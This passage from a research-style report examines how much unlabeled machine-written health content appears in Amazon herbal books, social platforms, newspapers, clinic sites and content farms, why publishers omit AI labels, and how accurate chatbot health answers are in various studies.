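The most detailed figure for a health topic comes from Originality.ai, which sells AI detection software. In *82% of Amazon "Herbal Remedies" Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written*, Fraiman (2025) used the company's own detector to examine paperbacks in one Amazon category.

The study covered English-language books on Amazon's US site that first appeared between January 1 and September 30, 2025. A book needed an average rating of at least four stars, but a single review was enough. These rules left 558 titles, at most about a quarter of what the category had gained in those months. For each title, Fraiman ran the detector on up to three pieces of text:

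- the free preview, which mostly contains the introduction, the table of contents and the first chapter
- the sales description
- the author's biography

The detector classified 455 of the 558 books (82%) as at least partly AI-written. It flagged at least one of the three texts in 96% of the books.

Fraiman reports no test of the detector on herbal books from before ChatGPT, so we don't know how often it wrongly flags human-written books in this genre. But false flags matter less when the flagged share is this high. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one in five human-written books, the AI-written share would still be at least 77%.

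A bigger limitation is that Fraiman did not scan any book in full. An author who writes every recipe may still have a model draft the introduction or the sales copy. The four-star minimum could also have skewed the sample, because it removed books that buyers disliked but kept those whose only review was favorable.

Fraiman's claim that 77% of titles used AI in all three texts can't be right as stated, because the detector flagged only 38% of the biographies. Most of the other biographies were missing or too short to scan, so the 77% may refer to books in which every text long enough to scan was flagged.

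Originality.ai also has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. The article urges Amazon to check every submitted book for AI, which is the kind of service the company sells. It says the company chose herbal remedies because bad advice about them is dangerous, so the category was not random.

Other evidence about some of the books supports the detector's verdict. *The Natural Healing Handbook* was the category's bestseller for most of the summer of 2025, with 518 reviews averaging 4.7 stars by October. Fraiman found no trace of its author, "Luna Filby", or of the herbalists whose praise appears on its sales page. One buyer who wanted help with blood sugar complained that a recipe's instructions used completely different ingredients from the ones it listed.

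Another flagged book describes a mother whose bladder infections went away after she took echinacea, a herbal extract. Fraiman objects that such stories leave out the risks. Echinacea can cause rashes and diarrhea, children under 12 should not take it, and its effects when taken with prescription drugs are unknown. Nineteen of the 558 titles invoked "Dr. Sebi", a herbalist without a medical degree who promoted herbs as a treatment for cancer and AIDS.

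Machine-written text may be only somewhat more common in herbal remedy books than in other books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran the AI detector Pangram on more than 50,000 randomly selected Amazon ebooks on all subjects. They detected AI use in 30% of new titles in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% at some point during 2025. Comparing that 60% with the 82% for herbal books gives only a rough estimate of the difference, because the detectors and book formats differ.

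In both studies, books with detected AI use attracted fewer reviews or ratings than the others. In Fraiman's, flagged books averaged 22 reviews and the rest averaged 35. Machine text therefore probably makes up a smaller share of what people read about herbal remedies than of the titles on sale. Buyers can't easily avoid it, because Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content to the company but doesn't show that information to customers.

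### Medium, Quora, Reddit and LinkedIn

Studies of social platforms rarely separate health from other subjects, and several are old. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on the output of 12 models and applied it to 2.4 million posts. On the blogging platform Medium, the flagged share rose from about 2% at the start of 2022 to 37% in October 2024. On the question-and-answer site Quora, it peaked at 39% in August 2023 and fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. On Reddit, the share stayed below 3%, and the detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of older, human-written Reddit comments.

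Sun and colleagues broke down only Medium by topic, because they found the range of subjects on Quora and Reddit too wide to classify. The machine-written share rose in all nine topics they tracked and was highest in technology and software development. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) comes closer to health by including Reddit's r/health and r/mentalhealth among 51 communities. But it groups r/health with r/worldnews and r/askscience as places to seek information, and r/mentalhealth with r/GetMotivated as a source of support. Readers can therefore infer little about health from either group's average.

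The newest data come from *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, in which Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on almost a million LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. The detector classified 23% of them as AI-generated, compared with 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT. If it still wrongly flags human posts at that rate, the true share is 18%, or higher if it also misses some machine text. The researchers sorted posts into 17 topics, including health, but the differences they emphasize concern politics, employment and technology.

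Readers don't consistently ignore such posts. On Medium, posts the detector flagged as AI-written averaged 69 likes, compared with 128 for other posts. On LinkedIn, an author's posts with higher AI scores got slightly more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts, mostly because they were longer and contained fewer links.

### Health websites

There appears to be no representative sample of ordinary health websites. Researchers have studied professional literature, including open-access medical articles (Crotty and Kothari, 2026, *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*), but most patients don't read medical journals. The large web studies divide pages by domain, language and links instead of by subject.

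Evidence on clinic websites is anecdotal. He and Govindan found many sites dominated by machine-written text that serve as digital business cards with an appointment form. They list behavioral health clinics among the owners, along with plumbers and heating contractors, but don't count clinics separately.

There is no good figure for health pages in other languages either. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of all pages with no English contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, about half the share for English-only pages. But the researchers had no test data for the languages of more than half of the non-English pages, and Open Pangram missed most machine text even in the languages they could test.

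The LinkedIn scores may also be unreliable across languages. Brazil had the highest average AI score of the 20 countries Wu and colleagues compared, but Brazilians' English posts scored slightly lower than Americans' posts. Brazilians may use AI more when they write in Portuguese, or the detector may mistake ordinary Portuguese for machine text. Machine translation adds to the uncertainty, because He and Govindan cite research showing that much of the web text in less common languages is machine-translated.

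Without a sample of health pages, we can't say whether the share of machine-written text is higher or lower for health than for the web as a whole. The herbal book study suggests it is higher, at least where sellers can publish without review. Basic health articles are also easy to produce with a model, and clinics and supplement shops gain from the traffic. But governments, universities and large hospitals publish much health information too, and machine text is relatively rare on official and well-linked sites.

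The machine-written share of health information probably varies a lot, from a few percent of pages on government sites to around half of new articles on commercial sites. The estimate for commercial sites is based on the assumption that health articles resemble the articles in Graphite's sample, which no study has tested.

Measuring the machine-written share directly would be fairly cheap. To estimate a share of around 20% to within two percentage points, researchers would need about 1,500 randomly chosen health pages, or more if many came from the same sites. They would also need a similar number from before ChatGPT to measure how often the detector wrongly flags health writing. Running Pangram on 1,320 pages cost He and Govindan about $100, so the detection might cost a few hundred dollars.

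Deciding which pages to sample would be harder. A random draw from all health pages would probably include many little-visited clinic and supplement sites, while a sample weighted by readership would lean toward WebMD and the Mayo Clinic. If health pages follow the web-wide pattern, the first sample would contain considerably more machine-written text than the second.

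## Who publishes machine-written health text and why it goes unlabeled

Most machine-dominated websites exist to make money. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of those in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of other sites. They counted a site as having one if it sold a service, carried ads or affiliate links, or consisted of articles meant to attract search traffic. The publishers range from anonymous networks with hundreds of thousands of pages to small clinics and local newspapers.

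### What an article costs

A carefully made health article is expensive because several skilled people work on it. The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,100 members, lists typical rates of $1.00–1.50 a word for medical writing, 3–5 cents a word for medical copyediting and $50–60 an hour for fact-checking. At those rates, a 1,000-word article with two hours of fact-checking would cost about $1,130 to $1,670, before any fee for a doctor's review. A general blog writer would charge $250–450 for the same length.

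AI cuts these costs sharply. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software and an AI writing tool, surveyed 879 marketers in several industries. *AI Content Is 4.7x Cheaper Than Human Content* (Law, 2025) reports that a blog post cost an average of $131 at companies that used AI and $611 at those that didn't. The $611 average is uncertain because the published percentages imply that it is based on only about 80 people, and that three answers above $5,000 account for about $180 of it. But typical costs also differed, since 87% of AI users paid $100 or less per post, while 61% of the others paid more than that.

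The remaining cost is mostly people's time. Goizueta Business School's *AI-Generated Content is a Game Changer for Marketers, but at What Cost?* describes an experiment in which copywriters took about four hours to write a page, while a model and a human editor took 30 minutes.

Two hours of professional fact-checking costs at least $100, so a post that costs less than that can't include it unless salaried staff do the checking and their time is left out of the post's cost. Yet in Ahrefs' *The State of AI in Content Marketing* (2025), 80% of AI users said they manually review AI content for accuracy and 35% said they work with subject experts, though many of these reviews are probably quick.

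The companies that used AI spent about as much on content as those that did not ($2,475 a month compared with $2,442), but published a median of 17 articles instead of 12. If health publishers behave the same way, they put the money they save on writers into more articles rather than medical review.

### How an article earns its money back

Many sites rely on programmatic advertising, where software places the ads and the publisher never has to find an advertiser. If a site earns $5 per 1,000 views (an invented figure), an article that cost $1,300 needs 260,000 views to break even, one that cost $50 needs 10,000, and one that a model produced unsupervised for 10 cents needs 20. A publisher with very cheap articles can therefore profit from questions that few people ask, such as whether a particular herb interacts with a particular drug, and models are most likely to be wrong on these questions.

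Findings by He and Govindan suggest that machine-dominated sites rely on one-off visits. These sites were more likely than others to use AdSense, Google's entry-level advertising service (16.9% against 12.1%), and less likely to have subscription or donation links (3.1% against 8.6%). If their publishers don't expect readers to return, they lose little when an article disappoints.

Affiliate links earn the publisher a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. A health blog without ads or affiliate links can still make money by selling links to other sites, because search engines treat a link as a sign of quality. Researchers He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical machine-dominated sites with no ads or affiliate links. All 32 linked to sites that pay a Russian network called SAPE to raise their search rankings.

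### Networks of content sites

The largest group that He and Govindan traced to one owner had 18 sites, which all sent their advertising income to the same AdSense account. The sites covered recipes, home and lifestyle, and each was built around a narrow keyword such as "eggs". Together they had over 290,000 posts, with between 8,358 and 26,316 on each site. Each site credited all its posts to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait and a generic biography.

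Some owners reuse old web addresses. Of the 2,470 machine-dominated sites that He and Govindan found in Bing's results for how-to questions, 1,669 had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a third of those addresses had been nearly empty or inactive before machine text filled them. HackySackGame.com, for example, showed only a placeholder page in 2013 and later hosted advice about injuries. Most of the rest had switched from human to machine text, and they seem to have started publishing faster. The typical site that switched had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it, compared with 0.7 times as many for other sites.

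Other companies buy publications that still have readers. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media acquired sites on subjects such as space travel, business and parenting, then published thousands of AI-generated articles a month on them. Former insiders said the company had dismissed a large share of its writers. In 2025 it claimed more than 50 million page views a month, which outsiders can't easily verify. Some of its invented authors had fake credentials as subject experts. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that most of the traffic seemed to come from Google and that the company stopped publishing after the investigation appeared.

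NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, keeps the best-known count of such operations. By March 17, 2026, its analysts Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, had identified 3,006 "AI content farm" sites in 16 languages. A site must meet four criteria:

- AI clearly produces a substantial part of its content.
- There is strong evidence that it publishes without significant human oversight.
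- An average reader could assume that people write it.
- It doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI.

The sites often originate false claims, including some about public health. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* describes an early NewsGuard count that found only 49 sites, with health among their topics.

NewsGuard's count is probably far too low. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that one investigator has identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone, though perhaps with looser criteria. NewsGuard's list also can't be used to estimate how common labels are, because it excludes clearly labeled sites.

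Data from DoubleVerify, an ad measurement firm, suggest that the number of sites with low-quality AI content rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*). Their total traffic quadrupled, so the average site had less traffic. Monthly requests for ads on pages with such content rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September.

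### Clinics and small health businesses

A clinic can recover the cost of its articles through bookings, without advertising income. If a first appointment brings in $150 and a post costs $50, one booking pays for three posts. This is consistent with the appointment forms He and Govindan saw on clinic sites dominated by machine-written text.

Marketers often treat such blogs as a way to appear in search results. Erika Varangouli, a marketing executive quoted by Ahrefs, says companies usually care less about a blog's tone than about publishing content "to rank". Clinics have more to lose from a false page than an anonymous network does, and they employ people who could catch the error. No study appears to have measured how often those people read blog posts before they go online.

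Businesses like these may mostly publish AI-assisted text. Half of the marketers in the Ahrefs survey said they never publish pure AI content, and only 4% said it made up more than three quarters of what they publish. But anyone could take the survey, and respondents had reason to describe their work favorably.

### Newspapers and magazines

The testosterone article in *Men's Journal* showed that an established magazine can publish faulty text assembled with AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* provides the best evidence on how common AI use is in the press. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. The researchers, two of whom work for Pangram, ran each article through the company's AI detector and used a language model to assign its topic. The detector labeled 5.2% of the articles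 AI-generated and about 4% mixed, for a total of 9.1%.

Health was above average:

| Group of articles | Share with detected AI use |
| --- | --- |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Newspapers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| English-language articles | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |

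The topic figures are approximate, because people who rechecked 100 of the model's topic labels agreed with 77% of them on average. Most of the AI use in other languages was in Spanish. Machine translation of human-written articles probably doesn't explain this AI use, since translating a sample of English articles tended to lower their AI scores.

Detected AI use also varies by newspaper owner. It exceeded 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and stayed below 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns the *Washington Post*. A reader's exposure to unlabeled health text may therefore depend on which company owns the local paper.

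The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, two had one forbidding it, and 186 had none that the researchers could find.

The researchers also checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles for invented or incorrect claims, such as fabricated quotes and wrong statistics. They found at least one such claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. The articles covered all subjects, so the error rate for health could be different. Less editing may explain some of the gap, because small newspapers use AI more and probably have fewer people to check what they print.

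Some of the flagged text gave personal advice. The researchers found AI-generated replies in the syndicated column *Dear Annie*, and Pangram flagged part of a *Washington Post* advice column's reply to a lonely reader as AI-generated.

### Invented experts in human-written articles

An article written by a journalist can still contain machine text, because the people journalists quote also use AI. British newspapers have repeatedly quoted health experts who don't exist. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 apparently fake experts, across all subjects, who had featured over 1,000 times in the British press. One was "Barbara Santini", supposedly a psychiatrist who worked for an online sex-toy shop. She appeared in British media dozens of times.

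Companies invent these people to get links. A public relations firm emails journalists a quotable tip from its client's "expert", and a newspaper that uses the tip may link to the client's website. Search engines give weight to newspaper links, so the client's shop then ranks higher. AI makes both the tips and the experts' portraits cheap to produce. Pressflow, a service that connects journalists with sources, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge because it doubted they were genuine. One doubtful applicant, a "nutritionist", submitted a photo in which she appeared to be behind a three-foot banana.

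In *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) report that researchers checked 250 articles that quoted experts in five British tabloids. In 24 cases the expert didn't exist, couldn't be traced or wasn't named. That is about one in ten, but the tabloids had all published fake experts before, so the rate for the British press as a whole is probably lower. NeoMam's *The rise of untraceable experts in UK press* gives a figure of one in three, but it covers only articles that originated with public relations firms, and it also counts real people who show no sign of the expertise they claim.

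Real people without medical training may be the bigger problem for health. Waugh and Ponsford describe a widely quoted "gut health expert" who has told readers what their stool reveals and when to see a doctor. He is a real person, so he is not among the 24, but he appears to be a businessman with an online shop and did not reply when asked for evidence of his qualifications.

### Book authors and supplement sellers

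The cost difference is larger for books. At the Editorial Freelancers Association's rates for full-length nonfiction, a 40,000-word health guide costs $4,000–6,000 from a writer who sells all rights and $13,200–20,000 from a ghostwriter. If the author earns $3 a copy (another invented figure), the cheapest of these guides must sell more than 1,300 copies to break even. A machine-written guide needs to sell hardly any, which may help explain why detectors flag so many herbal remedy books despite their modest number of reviews.

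Evidence on supplement sellers mostly concerns video and advertising. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes a campaign that promoted supplements with AI-altered footage of a real professor, David Taylor-Robinson, talking about "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause. He never said this and is not a menopause expert. Techdirt reports that apparently AI-generated doctors and patients kept appearing in advertisements for Medvi, a health company that had received a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration.

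The person promoting a supplement may not be its maker. Conspirituality's *The AI Slop Machine is Worse Than You Think* describes AI-generated influencers who recommend wellness products through Amazon affiliate links. The same approach works with written reviews, but nobody seems to have counted how many supplement reviews or product pages are machine-written.

### Why publishers leave off the label

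In the Ahrefs survey, 84% of the companies that used AI did not disclose it to website visitors. The heaviest AI users disclosed most often, at 26%, but that appears to be eight of 31 respondents. Respondents could answer only "yes" or "no", so evidence of why companies don't disclose has to come from what publishers say elsewhere and how they work.

Some publishers don't label AI text because they fear losing readers' trust. Ahrefs' *AI-Generated Content 101 for Marketers and Creators* (2025) warns marketers that AI content carries "a stigma of cheating", and some newspaper owners see AI as a risk to their reputation. That concern can lead a publisher to avoid AI, as He and Govindan suggest many personal and organizational sites do, or to use it without saying so. Competition can also discourage labeling. If most rival sites don't label their AI text, a clinic that does may look less careful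 than a competitor that works the same way.

Some publishers also worry about search rankings. One marketer in the Ahrefs report calls it "extremely dangerous" to publish purely AI-written content because he believes Google detects and eventually punishes it. Ahrefs says Google appears to be indifferent to AI use in helpful content, and the most common answer among its respondents was that human and AI content perform equally well in search. Fear of a penalty is also a weak reason to omit a label, since a search engine that can detect AI text doesn't need one.

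Many publishers have no clear duty to disclose their use of AI. Legal requirements vary, and most of the sampled newspapers had no public policy on AI. A reporter at such a paper has to decide alone whether to tell readers that a model wrote the summary of a medical study.

Editors sometimes don't label AI-written text because they don't know that AI wrote it. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* recounts how a freelancer used a chatbot for a summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* that recommended nonexistent books. Well-known websites also published stories by "Margaux Blanchard", who was probably invented. Outside suppliers can hide AI use too. A Futurism investigation, excerpted on downes.ca, describes a training video from AdVon, which supplied articles to *Sports Illustrated*. The video shows a list of the best yoga mats under an invented writer's name, while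 a field in AdVon's system gives the source as "AI".

Finally, many people see AI as an editing tool that needs no more disclosure than a spelling checker. The newspaper audit suggests that newspapers might allow grammar checks and style edits without disclosure, but it is hard to decide how much more AI help should go unmentioned. The travel company Global Work and Travel admitted to Waugh and Ponsford that its much-quoted travel writer "Jessie Chambers" was not real. It called her "an editorial byline" that reflected its staff's knowledge, and said it used "modern content tools to support drafting and formatting". Pangram rated her blog posts as mainly AI-generated.

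The company defended itself by saying that real people supply the facts and review the result. The Arena Group said much the same about *Men's Journal*. If that is true, readers can infer little about an article's accuracy from the use of AI. But they can't check whether it is true, and when the author is invented, they have nobody to hold responsible.

Publishers also argue that the text has become good enough. Ahrefs' *AI Content Wasn't Good Enough. Now It Is* (2026) makes that case in its title, and current models write much better than those of 2023. Law adds that AI may let companies publish articles they could not otherwise afford. This is a serious argument for a rural newspaper or a small clinic with Spanish-speaking patients, which might otherwise publish nothing. It justifies using AI but gives publishers no reason to hide that they used it.

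## What errors machine-written health articles contain

The *Men's Journal* article on low testosterone, though old, is still one of the best-documented cases of faulty health text assembled with AI. It was the magazine's first such article, and the magazine's owner left a public record of what it did and did not correct.

### The *Men's Journal* article

The article, which had academic-looking citations, explained low testosterone, gave diet and lifestyle advice, and suggested testosterone replacement therapy as a treatment. The physician Bradley Anawalt pointed out 18 errors in it to Futurism. Besides the mix-up over hypogonadism, they included sweeping links between diet, testosterone and psychological symptoms, which he said the data don't support. He also objected to a claim about the health risks of milk, and said the article lacked many nuances needed to understand normal male health.

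Readers could not tell from the fact-checking notice whether anyone with medical training had looked at the text. At the time, the magazine's staff page listed five people, two of them part-time.

In a correction at the bottom of the rewritten article, the magazine admitted that the original had wrongly described testosterone replacement therapy as using "synthetic hormones" and had wrongly named poor nutrition as one of the most common causes of low testosterone. The correction did not mention other changes, such as the removal of the milk claim, and the rewrite left many of Anawalt's criticisms unaddressed.

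The magazine's owner, the Arena Group, said it was still "confident in the articles" and later argued that experts would disagree about the diagnoses and treatments. Experts may disagree about some of the 18 points, but the magazine itself had called two of the statements inaccurate.

Few people may have found the article through a search engine, because its code instructed search engines not to list it, as Search Engine Land's *AI generates article with ‘serious’ YMYL content issues* points out. A single article also can't show how often machine text is wrong. The technology site CNET, which had used AI to write dozens of personal finance articles, admitted that more than half of its AI articles contained factual mistakes, plagiarism or both.

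### Kinds of error

A plain false statement, such as the one about synthetic hormones, is the easiest error to catch because a reader can check it against a reliable source.

Missing qualifications are harder to notice than false statements, since every sentence may be true. Experts in *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions* gave machine-written leaflets on uncommon retinal conditions average accuracy scores of 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5. When asked what was wrong or missing, they most often named long-term surveillance. A patient who followed such a leaflet could fail to learn that they need to keep going back for eye exams.

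Outdated advice was correct when someone first wrote it. It can get into new articles when software merges archived stories, as Arena said its software had done. Readers of a 2023 article have no reason to suspect that its medical claims are older.

Some recent models still often invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* checked the references that three chatbots gave when answering questions about the skin condition. ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 between 10.0% and 58.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which reduces the opportunity for invention but leaves readers with less to check. A claim with an invented reference may still be true. Invented references also appear in research papers, where they do more damage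 because other researchers build on those papers.

Unsafe advice, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, can do the most harm. *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of machine-written leaflets and similar texts. One of those studies had ChatGPT write about eight common drugs, including insulin and the blood thinner apixaban, found the accuracy inconsistent, and advised against using ChatGPT for medication education. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewers judged 16 of 150 answers about recurrent mouth ulcers potentially unsafe, though they later classed five of these as minor.

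The errors that Futurism described in the testosterone article were mostly false statements and overconfident generalizations, and Anawalt needed specialist knowledge to spot them. None involved an invented reference or a wrong dose.

### Machine-written leaflets compared with human-written pages

An error rate for machine-written text means little without the error rate for the pages people would otherwise read. Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for type 2 diabetes in *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*. In December 2025, they entered four search terms into Google, Yahoo and Bing, took the top 20 results, and removed duplicates and unsuitable pages, which left 75 websites. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok once each to "create a patient leaflet" about the disease.

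Three researchers rated the texts using DISCERN, a questionnaire that scores the quality of treatment information from 16 to 80. They also applied four benchmarks from the medical journal *JAMA*, which award one point each for naming the author, citing sources, disclosing interests such as ownership, and giving a date. A standard formula estimated the US school grade a reader would need to understand the texts.

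| Measure | 75 websites (average) | 4 AI leaflets (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DISCERN, rated by the researchers | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| DISCERN, rated by ChatGPT | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| *JAMA* benchmarks, out of 4 | 2.74 | 0 |
| US school grade | 8.7 | 8.3 |

The leaflets matched the websites on quality and readability, and both did only moderately well. But the study included only four leaflets, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and Srinivasan and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof that they are equal. The websites also varied far more than the leaflets, so one picked at random might have been much better or much worse. The researchers classified the 75 websites by type, such as public or hospital-related, but did not check whether people or machines wrote them, so some may also have contained machine-written text.

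*Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google* (Smick, Ayoola and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to 21 questions about ovarian, cervical and endometrial cancer with the top Google result for each question, excluding ads. Four cancer specialists scored the accuracy of every text from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (correct). They rated GPT-4 more accurate, giving it a 5 or 6 in 86.9% of ratings, compared with 66.6% for the web pages. They judged the web pages at least half wrong in 14 of 84 ratings, and GPT-4's answers in two.

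This is the best evidence that a machine-written page can be more accurate than the human-written page it displaces, even with an old model, but it is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The specialists barely agreed with one another about accuracy (0.08 for Google and 0.11 for GPT-4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their comments show that they could tell which text came from ChatGPT. They also complained that some web pages were correct but didn't answer the question, and they may have marked those pages down for it. That would put a general page on cervical cancer at a disadvantage against text written specifically about stage IA2.

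Smaller comparisons mostly find that neither machine-written nor human-written text is clearly better. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Chatbot-Based Patient Education*, a pilot study on anesthesia for children, found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness between a leaflet written by clinicians and texts by ChatGPT and Gemini. Parents often described ChatGPT's text as clearer and more reassuring. Across the 30 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, most machine-written materials were rated good or better for quality, but only three results met the recommended sixth-grade reading level. The materials also tended to explain a condition well but not tell patients clearly what to do.

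These researchers all wrote careful prompts about specific conditions. A content farm that generates 500 articles overnight may get worse text from the same model, but nobody seems to have made the same comparison using pages from such sites.

### What DISCERN measures

Raters use DISCERN to judge whether a text makes its sources clear, mentions areas of uncertainty, and describes the benefits and risks of each treatment. They can answer most of its questions from the text alone. A leaflet that lists its sources and covers every treatment fairly could therefore score well even if it recommended ten times the right dose of one drug, unless the rater knew the right dose.

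Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* that the quality and accuracy of chatbot answers can diverge widely. In August 2026, they entered 11 common searches, unchanged, into four chatbots. The searches, such as "tfcc tear" and "tfcc surgery", were about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments on the little-finger side of the wrist. Two orthopedic physicians scored the quality of the 44 answers with DISCERN, and clinical experts separately checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading medical statements.

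| Chatbot | Median DISCERN score | Answers with a misleading statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 40 | 4 of 11 |
| Perplexity | 38 | 0 of 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 4 of 11 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 35 | 0 of 11 |

DISCERN quality scores were a poor guide to choosing a chatbot. Copilot scored highest, but over a third of its answers were misleading, while ChatGPT 5.5 scored lowest and made no misleading statements. The differences in score are small and could be due to chance, and some of the searches had little to do with treatment, which DISCERN is designed to assess.

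Some of the misleading answers presented an MRI scan as definitive confirmation of the injury. Ying and colleagues cite research that found such abnormalities in the symptom-free wrists of 15% of people under 30 and 49% of those 70 or over. A reader who doesn't know this might push for surgery on a harmless finding. The experts found no advice that met their definition of potentially harmful, which required a specific recommendation.

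The *JAMA* benchmarks have a similar weakness. The diabetes leaflets scored zero because a chatbot's raw output usually has no author, date or list of sources. A publisher could raise the score to 4 in minutes, without changing the medical content, by adding an invented doctor's name, a date, a list of references and a statement of ownership.

A language model is not a dependable substitute for a human rater either. ChatGPT scored the diabetes websites about 16 points higher than the researchers did, and its scores correlated only weakly with theirs (0.20, compared with at least 0.88 between any two of the researchers). But in *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information* (Arcot, Pondicherry and Chakraborty, 2025), ChatGPT scored transcripts of TikTok videos about irritable bowel syndrome and gave lower scores than the physicians did. Its scores explained 56% of the variation in the physicians'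 scores for videos by people without medical training, but only 9% for videos by medical professionals.

A pleasant tone can mislead raters as well as readers. Another review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reports that answers rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

### The *BMJ Open* audit

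In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues found that 49.6% of chatbot answers to health questions were problematic. Headlines often reported this as half of all answers.

In February 2025, the researchers put 50 prompts to each of five chatbots, collecting 250 answers. The prompts covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2. All are now old, and ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022.

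According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, the team wrote prompts that resembled common questions and familiar misinformation, and designed them to "strain" the models toward bad advice. Some were closed questions, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?", and others were open-ended, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" Two experts in each subject rated the answers, calling an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm when followed without professional guidance. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

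Experts rated 32% of the chatbots' answers to open-ended prompts highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They refused to answer only two of the 250 prompts. When asked for scientific references 25 times, they never produced a fully accurate list.

The 49.6% is the share of answers rated problematic, not an error rate for published health articles. The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and prompts meant to provoke it, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. An answer could also count as problematic without containing a false sentence, if it was incomplete or gave weak evidence equal weight. The experts did not rate human-written pages on the same 50 questions, so we don't know how much better those would have done.

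Rates of problematic answers are lower in less adversarial tests. The rosacea study cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who used questions from patients seeking medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%.

The audit's open-ended prompts may resemble the requests behind many published health articles. A website owner who wants traffic is more likely to order an article on "the best supplements for overall health", which matches one of those prompts nearly word for word, than a yes-or-no answer on whether hepatitis B vaccines work. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, writes in ScienceAlert that patients' real questions are also mostly open-ended. Nutrition, the subject on which the models did worst, overlaps with what supplement sellers and herbal remedy authors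 write about. For such articles, the 32% may be a better guide to the risk than the overall figure, though it comes from old models under pressure.

### Newer models

Newer models seem to make fewer errors. In Ying and colleagues' test, experts found misleading statements in 18% of answers but in none of the 22 from ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity. We can't attribute the whole difference from the *BMJ Open* audit to newer models, because their test used ordinary search terms about a single injury. Zero errors in 22 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

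*Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature* gives better evidence of a trend because it followed one chatbot over time. It found that ChatGPT's answers about children's growth improved significantly after OpenAI updated the model, but that ChatGPT became much less likely to recommend seeing a health professional over the same period. An article without that recommendation may contain fewer errors but still leave readers worse off when it is wrong about their case.

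Research on this subject is also published late. The *BMJ Open* audit came out 14 months after the tests, and Smick and colleagues published results for GPT-4 in September 2026. Most of the studies Li and colleagues reviewed used ChatGPT versions from 3.5 to 4o. Nan's warning about studies of older models therefore applies to most of this research, at least for basic explanations. Invented references are a partial exception, since the rosacea study found many in ChatGPT-5.2's output.

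### Checks of published text

Chatbot tests show what models can write, but publishers choose which drafts to use and may edit them. Two studies checked published text, and their results support different conclusions.

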